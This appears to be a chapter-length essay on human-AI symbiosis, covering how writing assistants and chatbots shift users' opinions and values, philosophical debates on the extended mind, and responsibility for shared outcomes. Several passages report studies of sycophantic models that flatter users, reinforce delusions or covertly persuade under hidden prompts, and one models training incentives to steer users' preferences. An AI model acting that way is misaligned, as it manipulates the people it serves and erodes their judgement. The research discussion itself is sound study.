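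People often pause while writing to think about what to say next. The writers in the interviews found that a suggested sentence appeared before they had finished thinking, and they started reading it. They then asked themselves whether they agreed with it, which took less effort than working out what they thought. Weak agreement could be enough. One writer had planned to concentrate on the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Writers often reworded what they had accepted or added an experience of their own, but they usually kept the idea. Even a rejected suggestion could supply the topic, since some writers went on to argue against it.

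The writers felt in control throughout because they could delete or change anything. One writer, who admitted moving away from a neutral position, said, "I have my free will, I hope." A writer can have full authority over a text and still choose only among ideas the assistant suggested. It is also unclear whether she will later remember where those ideas came from.

The session logs fit this account. The median writer with an assistant took about a quarter of the essay from it. Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 3.97 times the odds of writing about it, or 1.65 times when Bhat and colleagues counted only the words people typed themselves. These ratios probably overstate the assistant's influence, because its suggestions continue whatever the writer has just typed, so somebody who begins a paragraph on loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness. The comparison between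 groups is better evidence because the researchers assigned the assistants at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying than people without AI, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

The size of the effect may not carry over to other assistants. The researchers deliberately made this one opinionated and had it interrupt constantly, and it used GPT-3, which is now a very old model. A modern assistant writes better, which could make it more persuasive, since some participants took polished prose as a sign of expertise. But people could also use it in a separate window and only when they want help, which could reduce its influence. The change from producing ideas to judging them seems likely to occur with any assistant that offers suggestions first, even one without a slant.

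### Influence without persuasion

A system can affect what people care about without being told to persuade them. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas and fill in a questionnaire about their values after each one. In one dilemma, someone has to choose between a better job in another city and staying where their partner wants to live.

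Nobody had AI for the first or third dilemma. For the second, 150 participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the other 50 read a fixed, AI-written text about it. The researchers prompted each model to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend anything. The prompt named no values.

Compared with the people who only read, those who chatted shifted towards what the researchers call personal focus, giving more weight to their own interests and independence relative to tradition, security and the welfare of others. The shift was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model. It came mainly from a rise in values to do with getting ahead, and people did not report a comparable fall in concern for others. By the third dilemma, the difference from the readers had almost disappeared.

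Neither the researchers nor the participants were trying to change anyone's values. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a conversation makes people more aware of some considerations for a while. People who chatted also spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma, and the study cannot rule out that the extra time mattered. How much participants liked or trusted a model did not predict how much their values changed, so a user could not judge an assistant's effect on her by her opinion of it.

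The models adapted rather little in return, giving much the same response to people who wrote quite different things. Rahman and colleagues measured how similar texts were in meaning, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Messages from different participants about the same dilemma scored between 0.49 and 0.56 on average, while one model's replies to different participants scored between 0.88 and 0.90. Some of this gap may exist because the replies were longer and all followed the same prompt.

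The shift matters even though it faded, because people can make lasting decisions while their priorities are temporarily changed. For example, someone might accept a job offer ten minutes after discussing it with a chatbot.

### How long do the changes last?

The third dilemma came only minutes after the chat, and studies with longer follow-ups disagree on whether changes last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers retested 47 people after about two weeks and still found a change. According to Rahman and colleagues, the chatbot in that experiment was instructed to shift people's moral judgements, and neutral chats had no effect. However, *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) reports no significant effect on how people in the United Kingdom saw refugees two weeks after a chat, based on 521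 follow-up responses.

A much larger experiment suggests that such effects mostly fade. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) includes a pilot with 4,423 people who used a chatbot as they normally would. For half of them, the researchers used a hidden prompt to instruct the model to argue that social media benefits mental health whenever the topic came up. The others got a balanced account. While the prompts were active, the first group's attitudes were 0.17 standard deviations more favourable. Nine weeks after the researchers removed the prompts, the difference was 0.03 and no longer statistically significant. However, people in the first group remained slightly less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. The researchers had not registered the pilot in advance, but its size makes it more informative about persistence than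 a study of 47 people.

These follow-ups measure how the influence decays after it stops, whereas a symbiotic assistant stays in use. A year of use may not produce a large change, even though Glickman and Sharot found that bias increased over a session. In the main part of the stealth persuasion experiment, eight weeks of persuasion had little effect on political views. People may hold those views more firmly than their opinion of a face they have seen for half a second, and a writer's taste in opening sentences could be closer to either.

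Very few studies follow the same users for months. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites earlier studies, including one of 118 people over three weeks and another of 28 people over twelve weeks. In the three-week study, people became less attracted to the chatbot and told it less about themselves over time, so influence doesn't always build up. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-week trial of 981 people in which those who chose to spend more time with a chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it. But people who were already lonely may have used it more. Hopkins and colleagues call for longer, independent research.

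*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used chatbots most intensively at the start were using them more for companionship and disclosing more to them a year later. Sustained use was associated with slightly lower well-being. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically accounted for most of that association. The study is correlational, lost almost two-thirds of its participants, and measured attachment and well-being, not opinions or judgement. Nobody seems to have tested writers' taste before they start using an AI assistant and again after a year, alongside writers who work without one.

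### Why agreeable answers do well

Training on feedback depends on what users approve of, and they tend to approve of agreement. Excessive agreement or flattery by a model is called sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. The figure is 49 per cent in the version that *Science* published in 2026, according to Hopkins and colleagues. Part of the test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all 2,000 posters to be in the wrong, but the models disagreed in 51 per cent of cases.

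Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that was either sycophantic or not. After eight rounds, those with the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other experiment, in which people read about an imaginary dispute. One likely reason for the effects is that sycophantic replies less often mentioned the other person in the conflict or their point of view.

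In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions after one conversation, so the experiments don't show whether anyone actually failed to apologise. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) extends the evidence to three weeks. By then, people with a sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real social interactions and had begun to treat the AI as a source of advice comparable to friends and family. It did no more harm to their mood than a neutral or challenging AI.

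Sharma and colleagues looked for serious cases of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Losing a skill does not count unless she needs it to see the world accurately or to act on her values. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They used another Claude model to classify the conversations.

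Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a conversation could seriously distort someone's picture of reality, occurred in about one conversation in 1,300. Often the model confirmed something the user already believed, such as that relatives and government agencies were following her. When Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases of every kind, the rate was about 8 per cent for conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and under 1 per cent for software development. Some users had acted on what the model told them. A few had sent messages that Claude wrote and later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

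Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues also found that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more disempowering one. Together with Cheng and colleagues' results, these findings suggest that a harmful loop could form in which users reward answers that flatter them or make decisions for them, developers train on that feedback, and the next model produces more such answers.

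The evidence supports the separate steps better than the whole loop. Moderate and severe cases became more common in Claude's feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues do not know why. The kind of person who submits feedback may have changed, for instance. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether individual users were becoming more dependent.

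### Which preferences count?

Developers often say that an assistant should do what its user wants. This instruction becomes ambiguous if the assistant can change what she wants, because it could refer to her earlier, current or future preferences.

Carroll and colleagues model this problem mathematically. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good actions, a single reward function usually scores everything the system does. Their model lets the function vary with the person's cognitive state, written θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward for taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′ is then R<sub>θ</sub>(s, a, s′). An action can change θ as well as the situation, and the same action may score differently under two values of θ. They call a case normatively ambiguous when no single policy, or way of choosing actions,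 is best under every θ the person could reach.

In their simplest example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this now, but once it has happened he will want to see more conspiracy theories. The newspaper writer's case has the same structure. Suppose she can be either a reporter, who wants to do long investigations, or a columnist, who would rather write quick opinion pieces. Each week, her assistant either leaves her plans alone or steers her towards a column. She is a columnist the week after being steered and a reporter the week after being left alone. The reporter scores a week of steering at −100 and the columnist scores it at +100, while both score a week of being left alone at 0.

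She starts as a reporter. If the assistant steers her for four weeks, she is a columnist from the second week on.

| Preferences that count | Total if left alone | Total if steered | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier: those she had at the start | 0 | −400 | Leave her alone |
| Current: those she has each week | 0 | −100 + 300 = +200 | Steer her |
| Later: those she has at the end | 0 | +400 | Steer her |

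How far ahead the assistant looks also matters. Over a single week, leaving her alone is better by her current preferences, because steering loses 100 points in the first week and there is no time to win them back. By her later preferences, steering is better even then. But a short horizon does not always remove the incentive to influence people. Clickbait, for example, works immediately and loses people's trust only over a longer period.

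Carroll and colleagues argue that existing training methods make this choice implicitly. A recommendation system that learns to maximise clicks over time uses people's current preferences at each moment. The standard way of training language models on human ratings is closest to using later preferences, since people judge an answer after reading it. Cheng and colleagues' participants, for example, rated the sycophantic model after it had made them more certain that they were right.

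Relying on earlier preferences can trap people, even though it seems safe. If the writer had started as a columnist, the assistant would have had to keep her in that role and steer her back if she ever became interested in investigations. Charlie's therapy chatbot would likewise have reason to encourage unhealthy patterns of thought if he approved of them when its training began. Earlier preferences can even require the system to change someone. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate the life once he has it. An assistant that serves his original ambition would push him to become a poet and to remain one.

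Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find problems with each. Some encourage influence that people might not want, and others are too cautious to be very useful. One of their own proposals allows a policy only if the person would judge it at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences they could come to have. In the writer's case, that rules out any steering, because the reporter objects to it.

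This caution may seem right for the reporter, but it would also block good influence. A writer who pads her sentences, for example, may dislike having them cut until she has learned to cut them herself. The numbers for her two states could be identical to the reporter's, yet steering her from the first to the second would look like good editing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that mathematics alone is sometimes not enough to identify the right objective, and that someone has to make a moral judgement about which influence is legitimate. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage without a theory to help friends whose wishes change.

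The model shows the behavior that a certain kind of training reward would encourage. It is not evidence that present assistants steer people this way, and its example makes steering much easier than it seems to be in practice. In the stealth persuasion pilot, deliberate prompting moved attitudes by only 0.17 standard deviations, and most of that shift faded. The problem is more serious if small influences add up over years of daily use, but existing studies are too short to show whether they do.

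Carroll and colleagues measure a system's influence by comparing a person's preferences with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. An experimenter can estimate that baseline with a control group. The writer has no such comparison for her year with the assistant. Even if she now prefers columns to investigations, she cannot be sure whether the assistant caused the change or it would have happened anyway.

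## Is the pair one agent, two partners, or a person with a tool?

If the writer cannot tell whether her taste for columns came from her or from her assistant, it may be because the two now think as a single agent. The assistant may instead be a partner that has influenced her as a co-author would, or a tool that has changed her habits through daily use. The same year of transcripts could support all three descriptions, because the differences between them are about what belongs to a mind and what it takes to work with someone.

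### Otto's notebook

The best-known argument for a single agent comes from *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). It begins with the video game Tetris, in which players rotate falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Rotating a shape in one's head takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while choosing the rotate button and rotating the shape on the screen takes about 300. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not only to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would call what the implant does part of her thinking. The button does the same thing, and the only obvious difference is that it is outside her skull. The general claim, known as the parity principle, is that if part of the world does something that people would readily count as thinking if it happened in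 the head, then it is part of the thinking.

Clark and Chalmers extend the argument to beliefs with the example of two people going to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also had the belief before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. A twin identical to Otto inside the skin, but whose notebook said 51st Street, would believe the museum was there. Their thesis, known as the extended mind, is that things outside the head can be parts of a person's mind when they play the right role.

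Not every notebook plays that role. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case, which the writer's assistant shares to different degrees:

- *Constant use.* Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant. The writer uses her assistant for every article, so she probably meets this condition, but a colleague who opens it twice a month does not.
- *Easy access.* The assistant passes on most days. An occasional outage shouldn't matter, since Otto also showers without his notebook.
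- *Ready trust.* Otto automatically accepts what he reads. The writer should not, because language models sometimes produce fluent falsehoods.
- *Past endorsement.* The entries are in the notebook because Otto once accepted them. A newly generated sentence fails here, since nobody has accepted it yet. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this condition is necessary.

They expected the internet to fail several of the criteria unless someone was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting, but thought certain files on a computer might qualify. An assistant with stored memory combines both kinds of resource. If the writer saved a note of the lighthouse keeper's age and looks it up whenever she needs it, that note is a fair candidate for part of her memory. The model that composes new sentences for her is a much weaker candidate.

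*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the condition of ready trust. People should check a language model's output, so a model that someone uses well is "consulted, not extended". The paper prefers the term "AI extenders", from Hernández-Orallo and Vold, for systems that increase a person's abilities without requiring automatic acceptance of their output. Unlike notebooks, these systems are adaptive and capable, so their users risk manipulation, dependency and the decay of the ability the system extends.

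Oddly, it follows that the writer could bring the model closer to being part of her mind by no longer checking it. Extending a mind therefore doesn't necessarily improve it, and the extension can include errors, as when Otto's twin walks to 51st Street. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) applies this reasoning to people who develop delusions in long conversations with chatbots, and treats the delusions as distributed between person and machine.

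### Who starts the exchange?

Clark still expects personal AI to extend the mind. In an interview quoted by Downes, a writer on learning and technology, Clark predicts that people will soon get used to the idea as AI systems adapted to individual users become a regular part of how they think. But he adds the condition that the outside information must be properly integrated with what the biological brain knows.

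Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, examine one form that this integration might take. They built a chatbot called Digital Andy from a GPT model and a database of 58 of Clark's publications. When someone asks a question, a separate app searches the database for related passages and adds them to the model's prompt. The paper considers whether the database extends the *model*, as the notebook extends Otto, and concludes that it probably doesn't. Otto reaches for his notebook because he wants to go to the museum, while Digital Andy only receives what the app has fetched. One could equally say that the model is part of the app's extended system. This objection doesn't apply to newer models that initiate searches themselves. The three authors disagree about how much the objection matters, and the conclusion that the database probably doesn't extend the model is Smart's.

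If Smart is right, the same reasoning should apply to people. The writer starts the exchange when she asks for three openings, much as Otto does when he opens his notebook. But the experimental assistant that offered a sentence after every two-second pause put its users in Digital Andy's position, because the software decided when to supply material. By this criterion, mixed initiative weakens the case for counting an assistant as part of the user's mind, even though it makes the assistant seem more like a partner.

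Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, use "midtended" for creation that falls between intended creation, which a person directs from within, and extended processes, which take in things outside the person. The term fits the people who began reading a suggestion before they had worked out what they meant to say. Part of their intention came from the assistant, so it did more than help them carry out a plan they already had.

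### System 0 and the self

*AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) goes further than Clark and Chalmers and argues that AI should count as a functional part of a person's own cognition. It also argues that safety has to come from how the human and the AI regulate each other instead of from constraints on the AI alone. The paper defines the self as a continuing process that organises experience, attributes actions to an agent and maintains a sense of identity over time. It argues that sustained use of an adaptive system enlarges this process, because the system builds a model of the person and the person takes on some of the system's preferences and ways of reasoning.

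Much of their case depends on System 0, a proposal by Chiriatti and colleagues. Psychologists often distinguish System 1, fast and automatic thinking, from System 2, slow and deliberate thinking. System 0 is the processing that AI does before either begins. If a recommendation system selects ten news stories for the writer each morning, she may think carefully about which to follow up, but the software has already removed hundreds of others that she never gets to consider. Gutoreva and colleagues also give the example of Spotify Wrapped, a yearly summary of a person's listening that many users accept as knowledge of who they are.

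This is a good reason to worry about what happens before people deliberate, but a weaker reason to call the software part of them. A newspaper editor also decides which stories readers see, but is not part of their minds. Writers on System 0 disagree about where it is. Gaggioli and colleagues describe it as a layer external to the human mind, whereas *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (2025) counts AI and every other external support as an integral component of a person's baseline reasoning. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants were more concerned with practical effects. They thought that handing over memory and pattern recognition could free people for harder thinking, but would also expose them to manipulation through developers' design choices.

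White, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting boundaries, extended minds*, find Otto's conditions ill-suited to smart homes and classrooms that learn about people in the background, without an interface that anyone deliberately uses. They look for an account of the extended mind in active inference, a theory that explains perception and action as ways of reducing prediction error. This suggests that the old conditions may be too narrow, but theorists who replace them whenever a new technology fails to meet them will eventually count almost anything as part of the mind.

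Gutoreva and colleagues admit that nobody has directly validated their framework or System 0. They call AI part of the self, but they also give humans and AI complementary roles, with humans setting the goals and making the value judgements. At one point they describe the two as "heterogeneous cognitive agents". That sounds more like a partnership than a single self.

*Instrumental succession* (2026) argues that a much larger merger, between humanity and AI, has already begun, because language models are made from human thought and reason in human concepts. Even if that fairly describes where models come from, it does not bear on the writer and her assistant, since a library is also made from human thought and a reader does not merge with it.

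### Does coupling make something part of a mind?

Critics of the extended mind accept that Otto depends on his notebook but deny that this makes the notebook part of his mind. The writer may need her morning coffee to think, but the coffee is a cause of her thinking, not part of it. The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa use the term "coupling-constitution fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that something is part of a mind because it is causally coupled to that mind. This is probably the most serious objection to the one-agent view, because nearly all the evidence of co-adaptation is evidence of coupling.

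Clark and Chalmers have a partial answer. Coffee makes thinking easier in general, whereas the notebook contains the specific information that explains why Otto walked to 53rd Street. Saying each time that Otto believed the museum was at the address in his notebook, and that the address was 53rd Street, adds a step that nobody includes when explaining what Inga does with her memory.

The critics reply that explaining behaviour is not enough, and that a mental state must have content of its own. The ink in Otto's notebook means something only because people read it that way, while his brain states supposedly have their meaning without a reader. O'Regan argues in a doctoral thesis that even if a mental state must have content, this cannot show whether an outside resource constitutes thinking or merely enables it, and that neither side has a decisive argument left. The parity principle cannot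 settle the dispute either. It involves imagining the outside process inside the head, but someone who doubts that the mind extends could instead imagine the inner process outside and conclude that it would no longer be thinking.

### A mathematical test

Measuring the pair could avoid the deadlock over the word "mind". In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) propose that an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future. It doesn't need to have a membrane or reproduce, and individuality is a matter of degree. An ant colony could therefore qualify, and in principle so could a person with a machine.

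The measures use entropy, written H, which is the uncertainty about a variable in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. Let S be a system's present state, E the present state of its environment and S′ the system's next state. Krakauer and colleagues define three quantities:

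- Organismal individuality, I(S′;S), is how well the system's present state predicts its next one.
- Colonial individuality, I(S′;S|E), is how much the system's present state adds to the prediction for someone who already knows the environment.
- Environmental determination, I(S′;E|S), is how much the environment adds for someone who already knows the system.

These can give quite different results. Suppose the writer and her assistant each have a state that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the other's. Her next state is the exclusive-or of the two, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

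| Writer now | Assistant now | Writer next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Knowing only that the writer is at 0 now doesn't help predict her next state, because 0 and 1 are still equally likely. Knowing only the assistant's state doesn't help either, but someone who knows both states can predict her next one exactly. Each state alone therefore gives 0 bits of information about her next state, and the two together give 1 bit. Krakauer and colleagues call this complementary information. If the writer is the system and the assistant is her environment, her organismal individuality is 0, while her colonial individuality and environmental determination are both 1.

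This result does not show that the pair is one agent, though it seems to provide what the one-agent view needs, a fact about the pair that is not a fact about either member. The measures detect a pattern of dependence, whatever produces it. If the writer replaced the assistant's bit with a daily coin toss and let it decide whether she changed her mind, the numbers would be identical, and nobody would say that she and the coin were one agent.

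Finding the edge of an individual is harder still. Krakauer and colleagues point out that organismal and colonial individuality can only grow or stay the same as a system takes in more parts. Suppose the assistant gets a new random state each day, so that the pair carries 1 bit forward. Now add a lamp in the next room that is equally likely to be on or off and never changes. The lamp's state predicts itself perfectly, so the trio carries 2 bits forward and scores higher than the pair, although the lamp has nothing to do with either of them. Excluding the lamp requires a penalty for each added part, and the size of that penalty then helps determine where the individual ends. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* uses a stricter definition, in which a group is an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does and if any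 addition makes the prediction worse.

Biologists have begun to apply related measures to living things. *Community First Theory* follows small communities of *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism, as they grow to eight cells. At first, 97 per cent of cells were strongly coupled to their siblings. In the middle phase, the futures of 27 per cent of cells depended mainly on the cells themselves. Some of the coupling returned before the next division. If people and assistants behaved similarly, a pair might be more of a unit during a month of hard work on a book than in the month after.

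### The simulated user

No comparable measurements exist for people and chatbots, but Hu-Bolz and Stovold applied some of these ideas to the simulation behind their account of lost judgement. The simulated user, machine and environment each have only two possible states, and the user learns by trial and error which prompts lead to good knowledge. The researchers varied how strongly each party affected the others and averaged the results over 50 runs.

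The user and machine merged most clearly when the machine strongly influenced the user but changed slowly itself. Uncertainty about the whole system fell while the mutual information between user and machine stayed high, which Hu-Bolz and Stovold interpret as the two "operating as a cohesive unit". They conclude that a user and a generative AI system can form an individual in Krakauer and colleagues' sense.

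That conclusion goes further than the measurements support. Hu-Bolz and Stovold report entropy, mutual information and the direction of information flow, but not the three quantities that Krakauer and colleagues define. High mutual information between two things is neither necessary nor sufficient for individuality in their sense. In the exclusive-or example, the writer's and assistant's present states share no information, yet the pair carries one bit of information into the future. Two clocks set to the same time share a lot of information without forming an individual. Gutoreva and colleagues suggest mutual information between human and AI decisions as an index of symbiosis, but someone who approves every suggestion without reading it would score very high on that index.

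Hu-Bolz and Stovold also produced a case they call parasitic by setting the machine's influence on the user close to zero and making the machine depend heavily on its own previous state. Mutual information peaked early and then dropped, as if the machine had used the user's behavior only until it could predict her. Information flowed mostly from the user to the machine, and the machine's uncertainty shrank.

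This result is less alarming than its name suggests. The simulated user learned almost nothing from the machine because the settings barely allowed her to. She also kept a high level of information, so the run shows a gain for the machine but no loss for her. The result is nearly the opposite of Hu-Bolz and Stovold's scenario of growing reliance, because the user and machine end up largely uncoupled. The simulation does show that one-sided information flow is different from close coupling. Finding out which describes real users would require data from people, which Hu-Bolz and Stovold plan to collect to calibrate the model.

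### What a partner would have to do

Levent Alpöge's work with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis is a good reason to prefer the partner view. By his own account, Alpöge was more or less paraphrasing Claude's summary of the end of the argument. If Claude was part of his mind, then in some extended sense he understood that part anyway. It is simpler to say that Claude understood something Alpöge did not.

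Clark and Chalmers have a reply, because they allow that one person can be part of another's mind. In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's memory can do for the other what the notebook does for Otto. They mention the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered a name. His wife Nell went with him to 36 straight college championships and supplied the names. If that is right, a single assistant could be both a partner and part of the writer's mind. But Nell Wooden was a person with purposes of her own, and an AI would be a partner only if something similar were true of it.

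The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992), sets demanding conditions for partnership. Each partner must intend that they do the thing together, respond to the other's intentions and actions, and be committed to the activity and to helping the other with their part. Present systems do best on responsiveness. The writer's assistant takes account of every correction she makes, and an agent that can run programs will change its plan when a test fails. But this responsiveness has limits. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave very similar replies to people who had written quite different things about their dilemmas. *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* adds that in a well-designed collaboration, each agent monitors what the other does, since two actions that are harmless separately may do harm together. An assistant that has access only to the text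 in its window cannot monitor much of what the writer does.

Shared goals are more controversial. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) examine whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, looking at both their internal representations and their dispositions to act. They argue that the models meet key conditions from several philosophical theories of representation. If they are right, the assistant may well represent that the story should end sadly. But it would need more than that to intend, as a human co-author would, that *the two of them* finish the story.

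Present assistants seem to fall shortest on commitment. A committed co-author keeps going when the work becomes tedious, and feels some obligation not to walk away. The assistant will return to the lighthouse story whenever the writer opens it, but it will drop the story as soon as she tells it to, and would give a rival the same help with the same premise. The provider can also replace the model overnight. A developer could program reminders about unfinished chapters, but reminders are a weak substitute for having something at stake.

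Gutoreva and colleagues answer such objections by looking only at function. They argue that people often coordinate well despite very unequal contributions. A parent and a small child, for example, can lay a table together even if only the parent has a plan. What matters, they argue, is how the interaction affects thinking and behaviour, whatever the machine's inner nature. This is a reasonable defence of the word "coordination", but it doesn't show that the assistant has obligations or intentions, which people usually rely on when they trust a partner.

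### The case for calling it a tool

Ben Shneiderman's "supertools" are meant to automate a great deal while leaving people in control. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer chooses the subject and decides when to press the button. As Shneiderman recognizes, more automation doesn't have to leave the user less in charge, though people often assume it does.

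Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson attack the partner view more directly in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023). They argue that collaborators must be capable of comparable intentional action or moral responsibility. An AI system may have considerable freedom in how it reaches a goal, but some human always chose the goal, and that human may not be the user. If the newspaper set up the writing assistant to produce short articles quickly, the writer who calls it her colleague could easily forget that it serves her employer's aims, which may differ from hers.

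The claim about similar status is probably too strong, since a shepherd and a sheepdog work together without it. The point about ends is harder to dismiss, and it complicates both the tool view and the partner view. Calling the assistant a tool suggests it is the *writer's* tool, but it may be her employer's or the provider's.

Anyone who calls the assistant a tool also has to explain why it may change the writer's aims and weaken her judgement, which people do not expect of a tool. Defenders can answer that a badly designed tool is still a tool. But even researchers who want AI to augment people often describe something closer to a merger. *We're only human after all*, a critique of human-centred AI, quotes some who call for a symbiosis of human and artificial intelligence and others who compare AI to "power steering for the brain". It warns that people may feel pressure to combine themselves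 with AI because those who refuse will fall behind. Someone who cannot stop using AI without falling behind has less control than the word "tool" implies.

### Inside the skull

Users disagree about what these systems are. According to *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), some users of the companion chatbot Replika described it as artificial, while others saw it as a mirror or as part of themselves. Brain implants are a useful comparison because they are inside the body, so the most obvious reason for calling a device separate from its user doesn't apply.

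Some implants read signals from the brain and turn them into movements of a robotic arm. Under shared control, the person's brain activity might indicate which cup she wants, while software works out the grasp. Other implants stimulate the brain, and closed-loop versions adjust the stimulation to the activity they detect. Gutoreva and colleagues cite closed-loop systems as evidence that co-regulation between a person and a machine already exists.

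Patients with brain implants report different effects on their sense of self and control. In a study of attitudes to closed-loop stimulation, Klein and colleagues (2016) interviewed people who had received deep brain stimulation for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder. One felt somewhat artificial and wondered how much of what they thought and felt was still their own. Gilbert and colleagues, in *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2019), interviewed six people with epilepsy whose implants warned them of coming seizures. Some felt more in control and more like themselves, while others were distressed and felt they had lost control. One woman came to regard the device as part of her. When the company behind it ran out of money, she had to have it removed and felt she had lost part of herself.

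These are small groups, and their devices gave warnings or stimulation and did not share control of a limb. Still, the reports count against any simple rule about location. A device under the skull can feel foreign, and a program on a laptop could quite possibly feel like part of its user. The reports also cannot establish whether the person or the device caused a particular action or mood. Someone with a stimulator may feel that her good mood is entirely her own on a day when the device produced most of it. Clark and Chalmers quote a science fiction novel in which a character who has just connected to a computer system faces the same difficulty: "how do I know what is system and what is Zhang?"

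### Who controls the pair?

The choice between the three positions has some practical effects. If the assistant is part of the writer's mind, then deleting its notes could injure her. Clark and Chalmers anticipated this when they wrote that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. The one-agent view also gives developers a reason to test people and systems together, since a model that behaves well alone may still weaken its user's judgement. But someone who thinks of the assistant as a tool could support such tests for the same reason, just as car makers test how drivers behave with a new dashboard.

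Gutoreva and colleagues go further and conclude that once AI takes part in a person's thinking, external control is the wrong model for safety. But close integration does not rule out external control. A pacemaker is about as closely integrated with a person as a machine can be, yet regulators approve it, doctors adjust its settings and the patient controls very little of it. Who should be held responsible for what the pair does is a separate question.

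The three labels also don't show who has control at a given moment. People don't control everything in their own minds, one partner can dominate the other, and a tool can run on someone else's settings. How much control the writer has depends on whether she can see what the assistant filtered out, whether she can refuse its suggestions without falling behind at work, and whether the provider can change the model without telling her. If the newspaper also made her the overseer, it would need to know whether she can still judge an article without asking the assistant.

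## Who is morally responsible for what a person and an AI system do together?

People usually hold someone morally responsible for an outcome only if she meets two conditions. The control condition requires that the outcome depended on what she did and that she could have acted differently. The knowledge condition requires that she knew what she was doing, or should have known. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who gives a patient a mislabelled drug lacks knowledge. Most people would excuse both, unless the driver had skipped a service or the nurse had ignored a warning.

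Symbiotic AI weakens both conditions without removing either. The system's behaviour comes partly from the user, whose intention may itself come partly from the system.

### A year of discharge letters

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge letter telling the patient's family doctor what happened and what needs doing next. Suppose a hospital doctor starts using an adaptive assistant to write these letters. It drafts each letter from the patient's record, and he edits and signs it. The assistant also keeps notes on his edits and uses them in later drafts.

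In the first months he compares every draft with the record. He likes short letters and often deletes reminders about routine blood tests, because the patients have taken the same tablets for years and their family doctors already test them. The assistant notes the deletions but not his reason for them, and it gradually stops including such reminders. Since the drafts now need few corrections, he checks them less, and by the tenth month he only skims them. In the twelfth month a patient goes home with a new drug that can raise her blood potassium to a dangerous level, so she needs a blood test within a week. The draft doesn't mention the test, and the doctor signs it. Her family doctor doesn't order one, and she comes back by ambulance with an abnormal heart rhythm.

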